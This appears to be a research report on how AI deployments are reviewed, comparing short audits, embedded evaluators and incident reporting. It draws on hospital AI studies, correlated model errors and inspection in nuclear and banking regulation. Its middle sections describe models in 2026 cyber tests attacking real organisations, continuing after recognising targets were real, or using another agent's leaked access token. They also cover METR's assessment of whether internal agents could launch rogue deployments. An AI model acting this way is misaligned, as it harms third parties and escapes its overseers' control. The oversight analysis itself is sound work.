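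The disagreement with Epic was also about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The Michigan team instead used criteria from the CDC and Medicare. They applied these to existing records and could measure how much the definition mattered, whereas the radiology managers questioned their labels only after a failed pilot and months of meetings.

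The researchers used ten months of data, but two weeks would have been enough to show that the model fell short. The stays ran from 6 December 2018 to 20 October 2019, with about eight sepsis cases a day, so two weeks of records would have held about 110 cases. That is enough to estimate an AUC of 0.63 to within about 0.06, and so to distinguish it from 0.77. The researchers needed the model's past scores and the patients' records, but they didn't need to know how the proprietary model worked. Other hospitals with the same kind of records could have run this check well before the study appeared in June 2021.

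Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time an outside test largely confirmed the accuracy Epic had reported, which was 0.83 to 0.86. The old version ran silently on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84.

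The same records also showed problems that the AUC does not. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The model also cannot reliably score patients in their first hour in hospital without a blood count result. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour with no blood count available, and the study had to exclude them. Reviewers could find all of these problems by looking beyond the AUC, without being based in the hospital.

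The study counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If a false alarm prompted a doctor to place those orders, the patient could be recorded as having sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. A large effect is unlikely, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four systems. An observer on the ward might have settled the remaining doubt by asking doctors why they placed the orders.

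A failure can also persist after a study finds it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Does performance decline after deployment?

A tool can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the patients, the input data or the users' habits change. Researchers call this drift. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, looked for it in four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation, using 18 to 24 months of records for each. Nobody retrained the systems or altered their alert thresholds during that time.

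Kopanitsa measured ranking with the AUC and also checked calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match reality. If a model gives many patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them should develop it. One way to check is to fit a straight line:

log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

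| System | AUC before deployment | AUC in first 6 months | AUC afterwards | Slope before deployment | Slope in first 6 months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk estimates from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

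The sepsis system's intercept also fell to −0.41 in the later period. If that figure and the slope of 0.69 come from the same fitted line, about 63% of patients to whom the system gave an 80% risk developed sepsis. An auditor who checked only the AUC in the first six months would have seen a drop of 0.01 and probably dismissed it.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsens earlier and more consistently than ranking. The figures support this well for systems A and B but less well for system D, whose AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while the drop in its calibration slope was small enough to be due to chance.

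The decline was more closely associated with changes in the input data than with changes in the patients. In systems A and B, vital signs and laboratory values were increasingly missing when the model made its prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but it has to wait for outcomes. Confirming sepsis took 3 to 14 days, and confirming a diagnosis in system C took two to eight weeks. Auditors who watched system C for two weeks would therefore leave before they could score most of the predictions they saw. They could still score older predictions from the records, as Kopanitsa did.

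All of this took time to emerge, but no reviewer had to be there in the meantime. A short audit in month 18 could have found the same decline if the hospital had kept the original test results for comparison. A resident reviewer might also have learned the cause from staff, since a nurse or laboratory technician may know why results now arrive late.

The study has one author and covers one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check it. It also excluded any system that its owners had retrained or adjusted. That makes the results easier to interpret, but regular maintenance might have prevented some of the decline.

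Not every tool declines. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC stayed around 0.70 (range 0.66 to 0.74) for 19 weeks, though that would also have been too short to see much change in AUC in Kopanitsa's study. Another review, *High Time for Pathology AI*, calls decline a potential risk, not an inevitable one. It cites Vela and colleagues, who found some decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but it warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

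Many hospitals would not notice if an AI tool began to fail. Only 58.1% of those in a national American sample monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of these had no continuous check for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites only a small number of recent reports on monitoring in actual operation. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who monitor the 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic has put into use since 2019, also report finding few accounts of practical experience.

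### How far these findings carry

Each field study describes one place. Another radiology department might have had better labels, and doctors at another hospital might have welcomed a nurse's warning. Even the same software can need different settings at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's second model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one of the four health systems and 37 at another.

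Field researchers also have to decide which of the hundreds of remarks they hear matter. Lebovitz and colleagues reduced the risk of a one-sided reading by having all three authors review the full material several times, and they interviewed some managers repeatedly to see how the managers' opinions changed. They still had no independent measure to check their account. Elish was closer to the people she studied, because she also co-authored Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), *The Human Body is a Black Box*, a case study by the team that built Sepsis Watch. That probably gave her better access, but it may also have made her more sympathetic to the project.

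Journals and reporters have more reason to publish a surprising failure than a year in which a tool worked as expected, so the published cases can show that certain failures happen, but not how common they are. The tools at Urbanside, Lebovitz and colleagues' name for the hospital they studied, were fixed versions that could not learn after approval. AI agents that write code or use other software can fail in more ways, and their developers change them more often. Long observation may be more useful for these agents, but we cannot tell from studies of tools that score scans and patient records.

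The biggest gap is that nobody sent a second team to the same hospital for two weeks to see how much it would find. Field researchers with dated notes could partly fill this gap by checking how many of their main findings already appear in the notes from the first two weeks. A short visit might have missed a finding that appears only in month eight. The researchers would then have to ask whether it came late because the event happened late, because staff had only then begun to trust them, or because they had not known what to look for.

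## Which failures show only when deployments are compared?

Comparing deployments can reveal several kinds of failure. A fault may be so rare that it never occurs twice at the same site. Systems that look separate may fail together because they depend on the same supplier or model. Several systems may also fail the same person, even though each system's error rate looks acceptable.

### A rare fault in many places

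Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 records, and eight reviewers each examine 20,000 records from a different deployment. Each reviewer can expect 0.4 cases. People easily dismiss a single case as a fluke, so suppose that nobody investigates until two have turned up. When a reviewer expects λ cases of a rare and independent fault, the chance of seeing two or more is close to

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

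When each reviewer expects 0.4 cases (λ = 0.4), a given reviewer has about a 6% chance of seeing at least two. If the eight reviewers pool their records, they expect 3.2 cases in 160,000 records, and the chance of seeing at least two rises to about 83%. Without pooling, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the eight sees two or more, so pooling roughly doubles the chance that somebody investigates. Pooling requires no extra reading, because the reviewers examine the same records either way.

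In this example, a long stay at one deployment could replace the pool. A reviewer who stayed until 160,000 records had accumulated would also have an 83% chance. But this works only because the fault is equally common everywhere. Suppose instead that it occurs only at the two of the eight deployments that connect the system to a certain database, and is four times as common there. The expected number of cases in the pool is still 3.2, but a reviewer at any of the other six sites will never see one, even after ten years. Comparing the sites also suggests the cause, since only the two affected sites have the database.

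Pooling requires reviewers to recognise cases and describe them in the same terms. If they recognise only half, the pooled chance falls from 83% to about 48%. If one reviewer files a case under lost data and another files a case of the same fault under user complaints, the pool contains both cases, but perhaps nobody will connect them.

### Systems that fail together

If three hospitals' AI tools each break down on 1% of days and the breakdowns are independent, all three tools fail together on about one day in a million. If every breakdown instead comes from an outside model that all three tools use, they fail together on one day in a hundred. Each hospital's own log looks the same in both cases. A resident reviewer could learn from a contract that the tool relies on an outside model, but would need the other hospitals' logs to see that the tools fail on the same days.

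The same arithmetic applies to people who deal with several systems. Suppose five employers use screening tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all five reject one qualified applicant in 100,000. If the tools make identical errors, all five reject one in ten. An audit of any one employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared how competing commercial systems classified the same text, images and speech. For some inputs, every available system gave a wrong answer, and this happened more often than independent errors would predict. When one system improved, most of its newly correct answers were on inputs that a competitor already classified correctly, so the improvement did little for the people whom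 every system failed. They also studied skin-condition diagnosis, where models and human doctors both showed racial disparities in accuracy, but comparing several models revealed a further disparity that was absent among the doctors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models newer than those commercial systems. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and also found that models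 acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, all the best models will choose the correct answer and appear to share an error. Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from the work of an AI agent. Still, the results suggest that an organisation cannot assume its backup is independent just because another company made it. Nor can reviewers assume independence when they ask one developer's model to check the work of another's.

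### The breaches during cyber tests

The best-documented case of a shared supplier in 2026 is Irregular, a security company that runs simulated cyberattacks for several AI developers to measure what a model can do before its release. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests. In some of the tests, the models had unintended access to the open internet and attacked real organisations.

Meta, Google and Anthropic all traced their breaches to tests by Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) names Irregular as the partner in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic later found a fourth and attributed all four to environments Irregular built. OpenAI also had a breach in an Irregular test, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

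| Developer | When the breach happened | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | from April | Anthropic searched its own test transcripts on 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic found missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR | September |
| OpenAI | not stated | Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
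| Meta | not stated | Irregular told affected developers in late July | early August |
| Google | May | Irregular told affected developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

The discovery began with a different failure, the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed. It told Irregular, the supplier, on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI of its breach and of related incidents at other developers. The fault had previously gone unrecognised for about six months.

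A reviewer looking only at Anthropic could have noticed that the three July incidents involved three different models and fictional scenarios but all took place in or around Irregular's test environment. The reviewer would then have had good reason to ask whether Irregular's other customers were at risk, but could not have found out from Anthropic's records. A reviewer at Meta might have had only one incident to examine. After Meta's disclosure, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had reported, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular was in a position to know because it served both companies.

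Irregular was therefore the best place to look, and a short audit there might have been enough. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a security expert who counts blocking internet access during tests among "basic control measures". An auditor who tried to open an outside website from each test environment could have found the open connections within hours and protected every customer. A reviewer embedded at one developer for months would have found the same fault only if someone there had thought to examine a supplier's network.

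But a wide view alone was not enough for Irregular to notice the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The company runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within 48 to 72 hours. If the fault rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer examining 5,000 runs would have a 9% chance of seeing at least two cases. A tester with 20,000 runs from four such developers would have a 59% chance, if it recognised the cases. Recognising them was difficult because models in these tests are supposed to attack things, so ordinary monitoring software flags much of their legitimate work.

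### One shared fault or several?

The companies describe the common cause differently. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, in which its engineers had invented a company name that matched a real internet domain. But Anthropic's July incidents came from three scenarios. All three needed the open connection, but only one involved such a name. In another, a model published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of program packages, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

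This difference affects the repair, because changing the company name would have fixed one scenario and left the others able to reach the internet. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Outsiders have few ways to check the company's account. Woodward, a security expert, told The Record that it gave no dates, did not name anyone responsible for the repairs and included no criteria for verifying them.

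Comparing the transcripts could also show what the supplier's fault does not explain, because several developers' models encountered the same fault and behaved differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Its Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model eventually stopped. Google said that Gemini stopped before doing further damage in all three of its breaches, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

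Irregular argues that the incident it describes reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a reasonable point about capability, but it leaves open whether some models are more willing than others to continue. In its first report, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In its later report, it faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing and for pursuing the task even though it could cause harm.

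The later report also shows why a handful of incidents are too few to rank models. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in its transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. A fair comparison between developers would need the same reruns for every model. In September Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR can use that access to compare Anthropic's models with one another, but the agreement does not give it transcripts from Google, Meta or OpenAI.

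A separate incident occurred in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a test of models from OpenAI and another developer in simulated networks. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the cause was different from that of Irregular's incident. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub access token, a kind of password, that the other developer's agent had left in public. A reviewer inside OpenAI could have seen the model use the token without knowing who had left it there. UK AISI was running both agents, so it could see one leave the token and the other use it.

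### Four developers in one review

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the closest thing so far to a comparison across developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked each for the same kinds of information and could read the unedited written reasoning of the internal models it tested. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one on the whole group.

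METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. A review of one company could have supported a similar conclusion about that company, but would not have shown whether the company was unusual.

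Readers can learn much less from the report about how the companies differ. METR let the companies have non-public information about themselves removed or anonymised, and it mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices helped METR keep the companies' cooperation, but they removed some of the detail needed to compare them. It would be useful to know, for example, if three companies had the same gap in monitoring and the fourth had solved it, and METR could publish such a count without naming any company.

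Companies could also leave the exercise without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR found and left without readers knowing. This matters for any claim about the industry, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave. But METR did not give participants a right to approve the public report as a whole, whereas its earlier arrangements with companies had required such approval for certain reports.

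Asking several companies the same questions mainly reveals what they already know. Anthropic's fourth breach happened in January, before METR's assessment began, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so it could not have told METR about it in March. The report covered agents that companies use internally, so tests at a supplier may have been outside its scope anyway. METR also ran its own tests on the models, which can find things a company does not know, but these would not have revealed the state of Irregular's network.

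METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it asks the same questions, it could compare results across companies and over time.

### Why evaluators may have to stay in one place

A long embedded review is most likely to find a pattern across deployments when its host runs many deployments or supplies many customers. Otherwise, the review team has to learn what other teams have found, but the terms that companies seek for embedded reviews can prevent teams from sharing their findings.

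In October, Reuters reported that evaluators and AI companies were discussing a rule to stop evaluators from working at one laboratory while embedded at another. The companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. This is a real concern, since people who see two companies' systems cannot easily forget one while advising on the other.

If such a bar applied only to individuals, METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and the two teams could compare findings as far as their contracts allowed. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. By mid-November METR had agreements with both, so the companies do not seem to have applied the broader bar to METR.

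Having an evaluator visit developers one after another would be a poor substitute for studying them at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator who leaves one company may not join certain others, as one way to protect intellectual property. If an evaluator spent six months at each of four developers, with six months between stays, the whole sequence would take three and a half years. By the time the evaluator saw the fourth developer, the first would have replaced the systems being compared.

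Resident teams could instead send a short description of each fault to a small central group. The description might give the affected component and its version, the supplier, what triggered the fault and what happened next. Most descriptions would not need details of a model's design or training. The fault at Irregular fits into one sentence: the test environment can reach the internet although the model has been told that it cannot. But the supplier's name would have to stay in the description. If companies removed it as confidential, the central group could receive four reports of the same fault and treat them as unrelated.

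### Incident reports instead of residents

Companies could send such descriptions themselves, without embedded reviewers. Under a shared reporting system, every developer and supplier would report serious failures to one body, which would look for common causes. Such a system would cover far more organisations than evaluators could place reviewers in, and it would need less access to each.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. By 10 August, its entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) had grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases under Irregular's misconfigured test environment. Readers could see the link without access to any company. But Irregular had already told its customers by then, and the monitor could not include Google's case because Google had not made it public. ETV Bharat reports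 that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Even if Google was right, the case would have been useful to anyone looking for a common cause.

A legal duty to report could help with cases like Google's, depending on its wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. That rule might not cover the breaches at Irregular, because the internet connection was already open and the models did not have to get past anything. A duty to report harm, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would cover them more clearly.

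Reports also need to state the number of runs searched. UK AISI identified 19 events in its July test, two involving OpenAI's model and 17 involving the other developer's. This difference may mean little if the other developer's models made many more attempts. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is more useful, although it was incomplete because Anthropic's search missed some transcripts.

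The Next Web points out a more basic limit, which is that a company has to report an incident only once it knows about it. To look for further breaches, Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and then have Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Few organisations could do that. Residents with access to the logs could do some of this searching, and a reporting system could then pass their findings to the supplier's other customers. If someone had found Anthropic's January breach within a few weeks and told Irregular, the company could have closed the connection before the breaches of April and May.

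## What does the record of resident inspectors in other industries show?

Government inspectors have worked inside American nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses for decades. But researchers can't simply compare sites that have resident inspectors with sites that have visiting ones, because regulators tend to treat all sites of the same kind alike. For example, every American nuclear plant has residents. Economists have come closer to an answer by studying places where the amount of inspection changed for reasons unrelated to the businesses.

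### Daily work and powers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its resident programme in 1978 and has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. An inspector might visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch a test of an important system and walk through the plant to look at equipment. Residents also hear employees' safety concerns, make the agency's first assessment of any incident, and sometimes inspect at weekends or outside normal hours.

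A resident inspector who finds a safety problem promptly tells the plant's operators and informs NRC managers, who can consider enforcement if the problem is serious enough. The inspector also checks the plant's records to see whether it has made an appropriate repair. The inspectors' assessments appear in public quarterly reports, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, which dates the first trial of the idea to 1974.

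A federal rule requires plants to give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. It also forbids staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Charnock and colleagues list this rule among their precedents for embedded reviews.

American bank supervision moved from something like a short audit to something like a continuous review. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how supervisors once judged a bank mainly by examining, once a year, the loans and other assets it held on a single date. From the early 1990s they paid more attention to how banks managed risk, because new financial products could change a bank's position quickly. Supervisors now meet managers frequently, read internal reports and compare each bank with the rest of the industry. At the largest banks, dedicated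 teams do this all year, and some examiners have desks in the building.

When supervisors find a problem at a bank, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that describes the problem and generally sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank draws up a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, they can issue a public order, impose a fine, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. Most findings stay confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell how many the bank has fixed.

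Meat inspection is the most continuous of the three. Federal inspectors examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards, and a slaughterhouse cannot sell meat across state lines without their mark of approval. An inspector who sees signs of disease can condemn the carcass on the spot. This works because inspectors look at every animal and know which signs matter. Only automated monitoring could check every AI transcript this way.

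### A region that lost its bank supervisors

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. These lenders, also called thrifts, mainly provided home mortgages. The office moved within months of the decision and offered staff little help with relocation, so 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who remained worked in the field, and together they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, supervisors considered three thrifts a normal maximum for one person.

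*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment, because it came close to removing supervision while leaving the rules unchanged and had nothing to do with the health of the region's thrifts. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and the real decline in supervision was larger because many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day instead of several days. Normal oversight took at least two years to return.

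The researchers compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land development and related ventures, which a recent change in the law had opened to thrifts. The table shows how the region's thrifts changed relative to the others.

| Measure | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
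|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Core capital, as a share of assets | down about 1 point |
| Odds of failure | up 30% |

The two rows on capital matter most for the choice between reading documents and looking more closely. Capital absorbs a lender's losses, and the unsupervised thrifts reported more of it. They had inflated the figure with items such as goodwill and deferred losses, while the part that could absorb losses shrank. A reviewer who checked only the reported ratio would have concluded that these thrifts had become safer.

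Two comparisons count against oil prices as the explanation, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another supervisory district. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because it combines the measured changes in risk with a separate model of which thrifts fail.

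Detection also slowed. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the region were about three times as likely to have had less than the required capital a year before failing. Insolvent lenders stayed open longer, and some probably gambled insured deposits on a recovery. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also links costlier failures to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts.

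The end of the episode favours short visits. At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts promised 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and for many thrifts this was the first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous calendar year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The additional risk-taking stopped growing when the visitors arrived, even though they had no informal knowledge of the thrifts they examined.

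If all 250 worked for the full six weeks and divided their time equally among 500 thrifts, each thrift received three person-weeks, about as much labour as METR's first pilot at Anthropic. The comparison makes short visits look better in one respect, because the visitors arrived after two years of neglect, when there was plenty to find. They could also start enforcement proceedings. Kandrac and Schlusche think the visitors might have achieved more if they had known the thrifts, and suggest that the new permanent staff's growing knowledge helps explain why the extra risk declined in later years.

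The study is therefore strong evidence that having almost no supervision is dangerous, but much weaker evidence for permanent residence, because even before the move the supervisors visited thrifts and were not based at them.

### More attention for similar banks

Hirtle and colleagues studied a smaller difference, between banks that receive ordinary supervisory attention and banks that receive more. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises bank holding companies through twelve regional districts. Their boundaries have barely changed since 1913, but the sizes of the banks in them have changed greatly. At the end of 2014, the largest in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in its district but unremarkable in another.

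The study used confidential records of how supervisors spent their time from 2006 to 2014. Roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, these banks had a 15% to 25% lower share of non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying properly. Their earnings also fluctuated less, and the difference in risk was greatest during downturns. Earnings were an estimated 9% to 10% less volatile with 20% more supervisory hours.

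The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which suggests that they were not safer simply because they did less business. The version in the *Journal of Finance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), has the same conclusions.

The design is valid only if being large within a district affects risk solely through supervision. A locally dominant bank might also have more loyal customers or less competition. The researchers tried to account for this but acknowledge that they could not rule it out. They also could not see how well supervisors used their time or which actions helped. Supervisors may, for instance, have helped a bank's own risk managers in internal arguments or passed on good practice from other banks.

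The comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank is similar enough to match them. The excluded banks have the biggest permanent teams, so the study provides little evidence about residence itself. It shows the likely effect of additional hours, which a supervisor could spend on frequent visits or at a desk in the bank.

### When more inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in India in which doubling the rate of inspection at randomly chosen industrial plants raised compliance with pollution limits only slightly. The environmental regulator that took part normally decided which plants to inspect, but had to assign the additional inspections at random.

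The researchers' explanation is that the regulator had already been concentrating on the worst polluters. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In a model the researchers fitted to the experiment, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

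Giving every AI deployment its own resident would spread reviewers evenly, much as the experiment spread its extra inspections. A team that could move to wherever the logs looked worst might find more failures with the same labour. But it would need good information to choose where to go, and Duflo and colleagues judged that the regulator had poor knowledge of plants' emissions. They estimate that better monitoring would reduce pollution. A regulator that visits only the plants it suspects also learns little about the rest, so some random visits help it check its suspicions, even if they achieve less directly.

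The results from India and from the American thrifts are compatible because the thrifts lost nearly all their supervision, including visits to the riskiest lenders, while the Indian plants received extra visits under a system that already covered the worst cases. An embedded AI review should resemble the thrift case if there was almost no scrutiny before it, and may resemble the Indian case if it joins a capable internal safety team and several outside auditors.

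### The rust at Davis-Besse

A refuelling shutdown in March 2002 revealed severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid. The acid had eaten away the carbon steel and left only a thin layer of metal, according to a history by the NRC, which ranks the incident among the most serious in American nuclear safety.

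A resident inspector had seen signs of the problem two years earlier. A 2004 report by GAO, the agency that investigates federal programmes for Congress, includes an image that plant staff showed the inspector during the 2000 refuelling, with rust and boric acid visible on the lid. The inspector was on site and had the evidence, but did not recognise how serious it was.

The accepted view of the risk made inspectors less likely to recognise the failure. Regulators and engineers already knew that boric acid could corrode a reactor lid. But *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that extensive damage was unlikely because someone would detect the leaks first. An inspector who shared this view had little reason to treat a rusty deposit as an emergency, and extra observation does little good if the inspector has almost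 no chance of recognising the failure.

The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it found that the plant's owner had not made sure that safety problems received proper attention, and that the NRC had failed to combine information that it had or could have obtained. The regulator, the owner and the industry had also failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants. Only two similar cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987. A resident who knew one plant thoroughly might never have encountered either, so someone at headquarters had to connect them with the new corrosion.

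The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations to the agency and that senior managers endorsed 49 of them. The agency kept its resident inspector programme.

### Two failures at banks

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called the trader involved the London Whale because his positions were so large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had dozens of examiners assigned to JPMorgan.

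A Senate subcommittee investigated the losses and reported in 2013 that the bank had left the OCC poorly informed about the trades. Regular reports on the office responsible stopped arriving in early 2012, and the examiners did not press for them. They received notices that the office was exceeding its risk limits, but did not follow up on those either. The OCC learned how important the trades were from newspaper stories that April.

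Permanent staff should be better at noticing when a report stops arriving, because they know which report normally comes in which week. The OCC's examiners had that advantage and did not use it. An embedded AI team could automate this check, for example with an alert when a monitoring log arrives late or shrinks without explanation.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 when worried depositors tried to withdraw tens of billions of dollars within two days. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full.

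The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did not make it fix the weaknesses they had found quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Supervisors had found problems with how it modelled interest-rate risk and were preparing to lower its rating, but the bank collapsed first. The main failure was that supervisors did not act on what they had found, and it was made worse because they did not see how urgent the problem was.

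More time at the bank would probably have produced more findings without changing the outcome. The supervisors needed to decide sooner which findings were urgent. OpenAI's staff faced a similar decision in June 2026, when they received an alert about agents using a message board and let the evaluation continue. Both cases would get full credit if reviews were judged only by how many failures they find.

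As with the hospital studies, failures get more publicity than successes. A resident inspector who notices a faulty valve and has it replaced will rarely prompt a congressional report.

### From paperwork to the factory floor at Boeing

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the opening for an exit the airline doesn't need, blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Federal accident investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the required record of its removal. An auditor who checked whether the existing records were in order could therefore easily have missed the fault.

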